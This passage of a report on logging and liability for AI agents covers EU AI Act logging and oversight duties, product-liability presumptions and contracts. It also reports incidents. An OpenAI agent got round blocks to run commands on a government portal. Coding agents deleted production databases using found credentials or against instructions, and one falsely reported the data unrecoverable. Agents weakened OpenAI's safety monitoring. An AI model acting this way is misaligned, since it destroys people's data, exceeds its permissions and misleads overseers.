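|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it records events automatically |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can effectively oversee it during use |
| 18 | Provider | Keep the technical documentation for ten years |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 21 | Provider | Give authorities those logs on a reasoned request |
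| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and assign oversight to competent people with authority |

A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies.

The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the match. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) points out that the provider decides what to record for hiring, credit scoring and every other high-risk use. If several companies run parts of an agent, each keeps only the logs it controls, so perhaps none has the whole record.

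The EU AI Act doesn't require logs to be signed. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* reproduces the amended text, which mentions no signature, hash or other protection against tampering, so a provider could probably comply with that article using an unsigned text file. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attacks by unauthorised outsiders, but it doesn't address a company that edits its own log.

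Logging an approval doesn't satisfy the oversight duty either. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) treats Articles 12 and 14 as separate duties and notes that the Act doesn't specify a log of an agent's session. A voluntary security standard from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, comes closer to describing the refund entry. It calls for a record of the approver's identity, the time, the action's parameters and the outcome. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against over-relying on it, and override or stop it. If the refund agent were high-risk, an approval screen that omitted the purchase date could breach Article 14 even if the log recorded every approval accurately.

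### The postponed dates

The main high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products that Annex I covers, such as lifts, the new date is 2 August 2028. According to the Regulation's preamble, the reason was delays in writing standards and setting up national authorities.

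Mahale points out that the delay leaves two articles in force before anyone has to keep the logs that would support them. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation from the deployer. Article 73 requires providers to investigate serious incidents, and they must tell the authorities before altering the system in ways that could hide the causes. Both articles have applied since 2 August 2026, but the logging duties don't start until December 2027. A deployer might object that Regulation 2026/1744 also postponed the rules on which systems are high-risk, so neither article has much practical effect yet.

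### When an agent counts as high-risk

The Act classifies an agent mainly by its intended use. An agent is high-risk if it is an Annex I product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs a third-party safety assessment. It is also generally high-risk if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III, though the Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks.

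The refund agent is almost certainly not high-risk, because Annex III doesn't include refunds. It does include monitoring and evaluating workers, so if the retailer used a language model to evaluate each supervisor's work from the approval log, that model probably would be high-risk. The Act would then require logs from that model, but not from the refund agent that gave the supervisor a false reason.

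General-purpose agents are harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the marketing promoted them. The law firm Arthur Cox says the draft also covers linked agents whose combined actions serve a high-risk purpose.

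The guidelines aren't binding, and *Regulating AI Agents* describes it as unsettled whether authorities can go beyond a provider's stated purpose and consider how people actually use an agent. A deployer can take on the provider's duties under Article 25, for example by repurposing a general office agent to choose job applicants.

### The logging standards

Providers will look to technical standards for the detail that Article 12 lacks. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. But the Commission's request for a logging standard gives little direction. According to Mahale, its whole specification is 32 words long and requires the standard to cover everything in Article 12, without supplying the detail that the article leaves out.

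Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 provides the technical specification, and the European standard prEN 18229-1 connects it to the AI Act. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes prEN 18229-1 as covering all types of AI system, including autonomous ones that work in several steps. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026, when Smith was writing, and the German standards body DIN also lists its European version as a final draft. The public consultation on prEN 18229-1 closed on 20 August, and publication is planned for 30 May 2027, only six months before the first logging duties apply.

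The 2025 draft of the international standard, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, requires an organisation to identify its own integrity requirements. It lists checks for tampering among the things that logging "can include". In standards, "can" marks a possibility rather than a requirement, so this passage doesn't oblige anyone to use signatures or hash chains. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, says the draft also requires secure backups of legally required logs, and rules on who may read, write or delete logs. Such access rules offer little protection against an administrator who has permission to delete logs.

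The draft is more useful on what to log. According to VDE's summary, error logs must include failed operations, retries and fallbacks. A harness that followed this rule could not silently discard a model's reply as SWE-agent did.

CEN's *prEN 18229-1* has a clause on log protection, but the text can still change, so the final European standard may or may not require tamper evidence. Like the FDA's guide, the draft includes accuracy and completeness in integrity. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the draft requires the provider to keep the logs until someone could identify the harm and trace it to its source, which could take much longer than six months. But its version of traceability covers whether a system operated as its provider intended, not which person or company should answer for a mistake.

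### The new Product Liability Directive

The AI Act lets authorities demand logs but gives no such right to the people an agent harms. Directive 2024/2853 may help those people more. It replaces product liability rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault, and it treats software, including AI, as a product, as Inside Privacy explains. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

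Under the Directive, people can claim for injuries, damaged property of any value and lost personal data files. They can't claim for the defective product itself, property they use only for work, or purely financial losses. The Directive therefore wouldn't help the retailer recover its $4,800 or compensate a shopper whose agent paid too much for a lens.

Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Articles 9 and 10 make that easier:

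| What the claimant shows | What the court must do |
|---|---|
| Enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible | Order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it has |
| The manufacturer failed to disclose that evidence | Presume a defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Presume a defect |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | Presume a defect |
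| A defect, and damage of a kind that typically follows from it | Presume causation |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, and a defect or causal link is likely | Presume the defect, the causal link or both |

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. The Directive's preamble gives the lack of legally required logging as an example of breaking a safety rule. Once Article 12 applies, a court could therefore presume that a high-risk system is defective if it can't record events.

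EU countries must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer. Twelve countries had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven, including France, had taken only first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. If a country misses the deadline, people there generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company. Courts would decide their claims under older national law, which they must interpret in line with the Directive where they can.

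The national versions will also differ. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make the presumption for difficult cases easier to obtain. Finland will deny manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. An AI company might otherwise try to use that defence when an agent behaves unexpectedly.

In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims that depend on proving fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. National law therefore still governs fault-based claims, including many for financial loss.

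### A heating controller that freezes a house

Suppose a homeowner in Vilnius, Lithuania, buys a new heating controller in 2027. An AI agent inside it uses the weather and the owner's calendar to decide when to heat the house. The following January, while the owner is away, the weather service reports 14°F (−10°C). The agent treats this as 14°C and switches the heating off. The pipes freeze and burst, causing €18,000 of damage to the floors and furniture.

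A home controller like this probably isn't high-risk, so Article 12 wouldn't require it to keep a log. The Product Liability Directive applies anyway.

The owner may be able to get some of the data without a court order. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets users of connected products ask for the data those products generate. This should cover temperature readings and perhaps the heating commands, but not the agent's inferences. For the rest, the owner could ask a court to order disclosure. A plumber's report and a photograph of the controller showing that the heating was off should make the claim plausible enough for that.

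A complete manufacturer's log would contain the weather service's reply, including the unit, and the command that followed. The owner's expert could then find the mistake quickly, and the owner would hardly need a presumption. Reed Smith says a court can also require the company to present evidence in an understandable form, which may mean organising the documents before handing them over. Producing 123,000 "virtually useless" pages, as Tesla did, would be a poor response to such an order.

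A complete log could also clear the manufacturer. It might show that the agent ordered the heating on but somebody had switched off the boiler by hand. The owner would have good reason to suspect that the company had edited a record that favours it, so a signature and an outside checkpoint would be most useful to the manufacturer in this case.

### If the log is missing

If the manufacturer has a log but doesn't disclose it, the court must presume that the controller was defective. The Directive doesn't require proof of bad faith. The Key Largo victims lacked that proof when they asked Judge Bloom for a similar ruling, so a European court might have reached a different result on the same facts, though the Directive has no rule for evidence that turns up before trial.

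The manufacturer is in a better position if it really has no log. Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, and a company that routinely deletes logs after 30 days can say it has disclosed everything it has. The owner would then have to establish the defect another way. Switching the heating off at −10°C looks like an obvious malfunction. If the court disagreed, the owner could argue that without a log it is excessively difficult to prove what went wrong inside an AI agent, and that a defect is likely because the house was freezing and the heating was off.

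If the court accepts either argument, the manufacturer has to prove that the controller worked properly or that something else, such as a power cut, froze the pipes. That will be hard without a log. In the subpostmasters' cases, English courts made the opposite presumption, that Horizon worked.

A court won't presume a defect just because a log is missing, and an owner whose only evidence is a wet floor could still lose. Even for a high-risk product, the example in the Directive's preamble concerns a product that can't log. A company that deleted a properly recorded log too soon would have broken Article 19 of the AI Act, but it is less clear that this would count as breaking a product safety rule.

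### If the log verifies but omits the weather report

Suppose instead that the manufacturer produces a signed log with an outside checkpoint. The entry reads "heating off; owner away; outside temperature 14 degrees". Every signature is valid, but the harness never recorded the weather service's reply, so the log doesn't show whether the temperature was in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The manufacturer argues that switching off the heating in mild weather was sensible.

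The owner can answer with public weather records showing that it was −10°C that night. The signature helps the owner here, because the manufacturer can't easily deny that the system recorded a plainly false reason. Article 10 also expressly allows courts to apply the presumption for difficult cases even after the defendant has disclosed its evidence, so a valid log doesn't prevent this.

The owner's case would be harder if the false reading had come from a sensor inside the house. There would be no public record to compare it with, and the owner and the judge might not realise that anything was missing, whereas a missing log is easy to notice. The presumptions help people who can already point to a likely defect, and a tidy, verified log can make a defect harder to identify.

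If the agent had asked "Save energy while you're away?" and the owner had tapped "OK", the manufacturer could ask the court to reduce the damages because the owner was partly at fault. The log would need to include the message to show that it didn't mention switching the heating off completely. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* similarly argues that ordinary system logs are inadequate for high-risk work because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation and oversight that nobody exercised, rather than from a single bad output.

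### Dividing the loss between companies

The owner doesn't have to work out which company made the mistake. If a defective component, such as the language model, made the controller defective, the component's maker and the controller's manufacturer are both liable, and the owner can claim the full €18,000 from either. Neither company can use a contract with the owner to avoid this liability. This largely solves the problem of many hands for the victim, even without a log that assigns blame.

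The companies still have to divide the loss between themselves, and even a full record may not settle that. Mahale demonstrates the difficulty with a simple simulated agent. A retrieval step produces 0 or 1, and a later tool call copies the result 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is

y = ½ × retrieval + ½ × tool call

Each of these steps follows another step that has no effect on the outcome. In the recorded run, the retrieval and the tool call both produced 1, so y = 1.

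An investigator redraws one step at random, reruns everything after it, and measures the average change in y. Redrawing the retrieval lowers y by 0.5. Redrawing the useless step before it also lowers y by 0.5, because the rerun includes a new retrieval, so the investigator can't tell which of the two steps was decisive.

If the rerun keeps the original random draws for all later steps, the useless step's effect falls to exactly zero and the retrieval's effect stays at −0.5. The log would therefore have to preserve those draws, which the AI Act doesn't require. This method still fails in about one run in ten, when the tool call reverses the retrieval and the two effects cancel out.

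The controller's manufacturer would probably do better to negotiate access to its suppliers' records before anything goes wrong. Reed Smith advises companies to check that their contracts give them access to the information they would need to defend a claim.

### Objections about cost

The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 states that logging adds complexity and cost and can slow a system down. Industry has complained about the AI Act more generally. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause because they found the EU's rules unclear and overlapping, and the postponement gave them much of what they wanted.

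Nian and colleagues found that signing log entries adds little delay. Storing everything an agent reads costs more, as does hiring engineers and lawyers to find the relevant part and explain it to a court. Manufacturers can reasonably worry about weak claims brought mainly to obtain their documents.

The Directive limits this risk by requiring a plausible claim, confining disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and making courts protect trade secrets. Someone also has to bear the loss when evidence is missing. The manufacturer chose what the controller records and, unlike the owner of a flooded house, can spread the loss over every unit it sells.

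### Permanent logs and the right to erasure

The privacy objection is harder to answer. The heating log shows when a family is away from home, and a full record of a supervisor's approvals shows how fast that person works. The GDPR requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it once they no longer need it, and people can often demand that their data be erased. But deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, and nobody can delete an entry from a public blockchain. The EU's data protection authorities said in draft guidelines in April 2025 that technical impossibility doesn't excuse a company from these duties.

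Engineers can avoid much of the conflict by keeping personal data outside the chain. The chain stores only

h = H(r ‖ d)

where d is the personal data and r is a long random number that the company keeps with it. To erase the data, the company deletes both d and r. The chain still verifies, because h hasn't changed. Without r, nobody can discover the data by hashing likely names or dates and looking for a match.

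This keeps the chain intact, but after the erasure the log would prove that an entry had existed without showing what it contained. The GDPR therefore lets companies refuse erasure when they need the data for legal claims or when the law requires them to keep it. An owner who had the calendar data deleted could hardly expect a court to count the missing data against the manufacturer.

Retention periods are the more practical problem. Data protection law can override the AI Act's six-month minimum, and according to VDE's summary of the draft standard, companies need not keep logs indefinitely. But an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and the manufacturer can generally remain liable for ten years after the product went on the market. A manufacturer would like to keep its logs for the full ten years, but the possibility of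 a lawsuit is a weak reason to store every customer's calendar for that long.

A reasonable compromise would be to keep full logs for a few months, keep entries without personal data for longer, and preserve everything relevant as soon as someone reports damage. That would work for a burst pipe, but not for a slow leak that nobody notices for two years. The manufacturer could also store the full log on the controller. The company would then hold less data about its customers and, if the controller survived the flood, the owner would have a copy that the company couldn't secretly delete.

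## Harms by AI agents in 2025 and 2026 and who answered for them

Someone harmed by an AI agent on another company's servers usually has neither the agent nor its log. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website, and the government learned of it 84 days later, from an OpenAI email. People also argued about who was responsible when a coding agent deleted a small company's production database, and when Amazon blamed user error for an outage that involved its own AI coding tool.

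### The breach of the Medicare portal

OpenAI was training and evaluating the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website run by the agency Services Australia.

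OpenAI evidently had a record of the run, because its security team found the breach while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The team had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia's address for security tips from the public, and staff there found the message a day and a half later. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since said it wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared its early findings sooner. The agency was also slow, first asking OpenAI for details on 22 September.

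OpenAI said in its email that the model had found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without a private account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model saw patient records, personal information or credentials.

Some researchers doubted that the agent had hacked anything. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reports that, in archived copies, the portal's code automatically sent visitors to a guest page that needed no login. The files the agent had supposedly written to the server might have been chart images, which the portal had generated on request since at least 2018. But Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had found a way around blocks that repeatedly stopped its requests.

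OpenAI's email makes the innocent explanation harder to believe, since someone who requests a chart doesn't normally read program files or create a test file. But both accounts could be partly right. The agent may have entered through the open guest page and then used a flaw to run its own instructions. A full list of its requests and the server's replies would probably show what happened. Martin notes that by 25 September neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs.

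OpenAI's descriptions of the breach also varied. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says its models accessed government websites in ways they were "not authorised to". A week later Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee they had done so in ways they were "not directed to", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The first phrase is about the website owner's permission, and the second is about OpenAI's instructions. A log could show what OpenAI told the agent to do, but whether a visitor had permission to use a badly configured website is partly a legal question.

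At the same hearing, Anthropic said it had reviewed its transcripts and found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems. Outsiders can't check this from a company's summary of its own records, though it may well be true.

The research lab Transluce used public records from urlquery.net, a website that scans web addresses, to trace groups of agents that other researchers had already linked to OpenAI. These agents had probed the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and two American data sites in May and June, using real attack techniques, although their tasks had nothing to do with hacking. OpenAI replied that much of this activity overlapped with cases it was already investigating. Urlquery.net had unintentionally kept a second record of the agents' activity, which let outsiders examine part of their behaviour without OpenAI's cooperation.

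### What OpenAI had to answer for

OpenAI had set the task and chosen the safeguards, and no approver or customer was involved. Kwon apologised on the company's behalf without blaming an employee. Services Australia had configured the portal, so it may share some responsibility for the weakness, but it hadn't invited anyone to exploit it. Its security staff had to investigate and repair the system, and the portal was offline in late September. Bot Mutiny links to an earlier report that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review its agents' activity.

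OpenAI's appearance before the committee meets much of Bovens's definition of accountability, because a public body questioned the company about its conduct. It is less clear what consequences OpenAI faces. In October the committee advised the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

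A separate "rapid review" by government agencies made 18 recommendations, and the government accepted them all in November. One is to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review creates no new duty and sets no start date. The government published the recommendations without the review's findings.

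The review also proposes options for a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Australia's main hacking offences require that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, which is hard to prove if a company's agent acted unexpectedly. Australia already has a failure-to-prevent offence for foreign bribery. A company can be guilty when someone associated with it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent it.

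If Australia wrote a similar offence for AI agents, a company would use its logs to show that it had monitored its agents. Prosecutors might use the same logs to show, for example, that the monitoring had recorded a breach in June and that nobody acted on it until August.

### A production database deleted in nine seconds

In late April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Jer Crane, its founder, described the incident in a public post. The agent was working on a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials, which it tried to fix by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.

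To do this, the agent needed an access token, and it found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains. According to Crane, nobody at the company knew that it also gave full control over the account, including the power to delete data, and Railway had not warned them. The deletion took nine seconds and needed no confirmation. Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so they were lost too.

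Nobody had approved the deletion, but three parties had in a sense set the permissions. Railway decided what its tokens could do, PocketOS left a token where the agent could read it, and Cursor let the agent run the command without asking. Crane mainly blamed Railway and Cursor, while many commenters blamed PocketOS for leaving the token in a file and having no recent backup elsewhere. Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, said a customer's AI with a fully permissioned token had called an old deletion command that lacked the delay built into newer ones. Railway then added the delay to the old command.

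The rental businesses and PocketOS dealt with the immediate consequences. Customers arrived to collect cars and the businesses had no record of their bookings, so Crane's team helped rebuild the records from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data from its own disaster backups, which greatly reduced the loss.

The most quoted evidence in the case was the agent's "confession", which it wrote when Crane asked for an explanation. It said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment and hadn't checked, and it listed the rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands the user hadn't requested. Like the reason in the refund entry, the confession is weak evidence of what caused the action. The earlier part of the transcript is much better evidence because it would show whether the agent looked up the volume before deleting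 it.

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, despite instructions not to change anything. The agent then incorrectly reported that the data couldn't be restored, but Lemkin restored it with Replit's ordinary rollback feature. Replit's chief executive apologised and offered a refund.

### Amazon, Kiro and user error

In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had an outage in Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Amazon's Kiro coding agent make changes to the system. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment, and the outage lasted 13 hours.

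Amazon replied that the cause was user error in the form of misconfigured access controls. It said that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. By default, Kiro asks for authorization before it acts. Amazon added that the outage affected one service in one region and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption, so the harm seems to have been small.

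Amazon's explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because user error and AI error can both contribute to an outage. An employee with excessive permissions could have deleted the environment without AI, but this engineer might never have thought of doing so. If the newspaper's account is right, the permissions made the deletion possible and Kiro selected it, so changing either would have prevented the outage.

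The label also leaves out whoever set up the controls. The Financial Times reported that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, which is normally required. Amazon later made a colleague's review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that the problem went beyond one engineer's mistake. Amazon also had a commercial reason to prefer its own explanation, because it sells Kiro to other companies.

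### What signed logs would have settled

The public arguments over these incidents weren't about whether someone had altered a log. Signatures would have helped most if one side had released its records and the other had doubted them.

| Incident | Who held the main records | What people disputed | What a full, signed log could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | OpenAI, and probably Services Australia for its server | Whether the agent hacked the portal or used an open page | Which requests the agent sent and which the server refused |
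| PocketOS | PocketOS, Cursor and Railway | Which company should have prevented the deletion | The command and the token, which nobody disputed |
| Kiro | Amazon | Whether the cause was the user or the AI | Who gave which permissions, and which command Kiro chose |

Of these cases, the Medicare dispute is the one a signed log could have narrowed the most. OpenAI offered Services Australia "supporting evidence" in its email. If OpenAI had deposited a checkpoint with an outside party in June, the agency could have confirmed that this evidence hadn't changed since. It could then have compared the AI agent's requests with the portal's server log, which OpenAI didn't write.

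But OpenAI's delay did more damage than any doubt about its evidence. It had a record of the breach for weeks before its security team found it, and the team then took about another month to tell anyone in Australia. Signing a log doesn't make a company read it or disclose what it records. A reporting deadline could address the second delay, but it would address the first only if it ran from when the company should have noticed the breach.

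In the PocketOS case, signed logs would mostly have given each company a record of its own compliance. Railway could prove that the deletion request carried a valid token with the necessary authority. Cursor could prove that it had given the model a rule against destructive commands. PocketOS could prove that it had asked only for routine work in a test environment. Even if all three records were accurate, the parties would still disagree about who should have prevented the deletion.

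Other evidence would help more with that disagreement. The screen where PocketOS created the token would show whether Railway warned it about the token's powers. Cursor's marketing and settings would show what protection Cursor promised. The jury in the Tesla case considered similar facts about design and warnings, which an action log usually omits.

Amazon's log might correct an oversimplified story by showing either that Kiro asked for permission to delete the environment and the engineer agreed, or that the engineer had given it general permission and never saw the command. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving an AI tool, and Amazon denied that any such event had affected AWS. The log might help resolve that dispute too. But the people who could use it work for Amazon, whose explanation is in question.

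In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had weakened its safety monitoring. If an agent can switch off or edit a log, a second record is therefore needed that the agent cannot access.

### Rules that apply whatever the log contains

Courts can often decide who is liable to an injured person without working out why an agent made its mistake. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered a false statement by the airline's chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked about bereavement fares after a grandmother died, and the chatbot said that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline then refused the refund because its policy didn't allow applications after travel.

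The tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. It said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It found the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot. The correct policy was on another page, but the tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have known which part of the site to trust.

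The decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada doesn't bind other courts, though lawyers cite it often. Moffatt used a screenshot to prove the chatbot's answer. A signed log would have been stronger evidence, but Air Canada's defence didn't depend on denying the conversation.

A German court reached a similar result in June 2026, described in *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026). The court held Google liable for the summaries that its AI writes above search results, calling them "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Google couldn't escape liability by arguing that users can check the answers themselves, or that people generally know not to trust AI blindly. Courts have usually treated ordinary search results as a way of finding other people's content, but here Google's system had written the text.

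Both rulings concern statements, which are easier to attribute to a company than an agent's purchases or deletions are. They still imply that if the refund agent told a customer an item was returnable for 90 days, the retailer would struggle to blame the model's supplier or a warning in small print.

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, limits the defences available when a plaintiff claims that AI caused them harm. A defendant who developed, modified or used the AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

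Under AB 316, a plaintiff suing any of these companies must still prove an ordinary claim, such as negligence. The defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault.

If one of PocketOS's customers sued it in California over lost bookings, AB 316 would bar PocketOS from defending itself by saying that the agent had acted on its own. PocketOS could still argue that Railway and Cursor shared the fault, and Railway could reply that PocketOS had exposed the token. A log is more useful in that dispute, because it can show what each company's system did before the deletion.

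### Should the deployer answer?

Several proposals would go further. Schneier, a security researcher, wants the law to treat AI agents as agents of the person or organisation that deploys them. A company would be liable for an AI writer's errors, as it is for a human writer's, and would be bound by contracts its AI agent signs. Otherwise a company could escape liability for mistakes by replacing employees with software.

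This approach is simple for the injured person, who usually knows which company they dealt with. The deployer also chooses the agent's task, its permissions and how much human review it gets. Amazon made the tool, deployed it and controlled the permissions, so there would be little dispute over who was liable. Schneier accepts that liability could end some uses of AI. The German ruling, if it stands, could be devastating for Google's AI summaries, which were wrong about 10% of the time in earlier tests.

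A deployer like PocketOS is a harder case. It should probably answer to its customers, since they had no say in its choice of tools. But it couldn't inspect the model or redesign Railway's tokens, and a small company may not be able to pay for a large loss. If only the deployer were liable, the companies best able to prevent another deletion might have little reason to do so.

### Should the developer answer?

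That is the main argument for putting more liability on model developers. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) finds that large technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers, who often have less power and fewer resources and are not in the best position to identify risks. The committee wants whoever is best able to prevent the harm to be responsible for it.

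Rossini's *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026) also finds gaps in the law on liability for agents, especially for model developers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists liability and redress among ten gaps in British regulation. Others include mandatory incident reporting and controls on how companies use AI internally.

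The Medicare breach shows why internal use matters. OpenAI hadn't sold the agent to anyone, so rules about defective products on the market would fit poorly, and Services Australia had no contract with OpenAI to enforce. A rule that treats OpenAI as the deployer of its own experimental agent would work better, because anyone who runs an agent on the public internet to train it is using it, even if no customer is.

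Developer liability is harder to justify when the developer knows little about the use. Anthropic didn't choose where PocketOS stored its token or whether Railway asked for confirmation. If model developers had to pay for every such loss, they would probably raise prices or block useful actions, and deployers would have less reason to protect their own systems. Still, a developer can test whether its model tends to use credentials it happens to find. A developer that knows its model does this and releases it without a warning has a much weaker excuse.

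So the committee's principle of blaming whoever could best prevent the harm doesn't always make the developer responsible. Railway, which neither developed nor deployed the agent, could probably have prevented the database loss most easily, by delaying deletions and keeping backups elsewhere.

### Dividing duties by role

In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe responsibility for managing agents' risks as spread across developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects. In their view, none of these can make agents reliable and secure alone, which is an argument for giving each party its own duties. Their companion report sets out ten principles, including traceable identity, auditability, human oversight and least privilege. Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires, which would have stopped the deletion at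 PocketOS and the outage at Amazon.

The Consensus sets research priorities and describes good practice, so nobody can sue a company for ignoring it. Bengio and colleagues themselves observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. They think better methods need to come with stronger incentives and accountability.

Singapore's government published a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations that use agents to limit what an agent can access, divide responsibilities between their own teams and outside suppliers, and decide which actions need a person's approval. It warns about automation bias and recommends checking that human oversight still works. Under the framework, the organisation remains accountable for what its agents do.

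In Australia, the parliamentary committee that questioned OpenAI issued its final report in November 2026. It makes more than 40 recommendations and proposes a new safety regulator, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. A regulator could require a company to produce its logs before anyone has proved a loss, which a list of duties cannot do.

Dividing duties by role fits these incidents well. But an outsider could still suffer a loss even if every company performed its duties, and if several companies failed, each might insist that another's failure mattered more. Signed logs could make this worse if each company kept only the records that cleared it.

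The proposals can work together. The deployer could compensate the injured person first and then recover part of the money from any developer, toolmaker or cloud provider that had failed in its own duties. EU product liability law works similarly for the harms it covers. The injured person wouldn't need to understand the log, while the companies, which have engineers and lawyers, could use it to argue over how much each should pay. This would be hard on a small deployer whose suppliers had limited their liability by contract.

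### Contracts that shift the loss

Business contracts for cloud and AI services commonly cap the vendor's total liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits. They also commonly make the customer responsible for checking the AI's output before relying on it.

Suppose the retailer pays $3,000 a month for its refund agent, and the agent's confusion over delivery dates causes 50 refunds like the one for the camera:

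loss = 50 × $4,800 = $240,000

cap = 12 × $3,000 = $36,000

Even if a perfect log helped the retailer prove that the vendor was entirely at fault, the contract would limit its recovery to $36,000, or 15% of its $240,000 loss.

The vendor has a fair argument for the cap. It may earn very little from a customer who connects the agent to a system that moves millions of dollars, and it can't control how that customer sets approval limits. Without a cap, it would have to charge every customer for the risks taken by the most careless ones. The retailer accepted the price and could have kept a person in charge of large refunds. It could also have tried to negotiate different terms or buy insurance, but a small company usually has to accept the vendor's standard terms, and since January 2026 American insurers have had standard wording they can use to exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

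A contract can also make payment depend on the log in a way the customer didn't expect. If the vendor promises to cover the agent's mistakes only when a person has approved the action, the retailer's claim depends on the approver field. But the vendor may argue that the supervisor's approval made the refund the retailer's own decision. The retailer should therefore agree with the vendor in advance whether an approval preserves or defeats its claim, and what the approver must have seen for the approval to count.

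The retailer should also negotiate over evidence. It could require the vendor to keep the order-lookup results and model replies for a fixed period and hand them over after an incident. It could also ask for prompt notice of known faults, with a higher liability cap if the vendor conceals one. These terms would probably be more useful in a dispute than a promise to sign every log entry.

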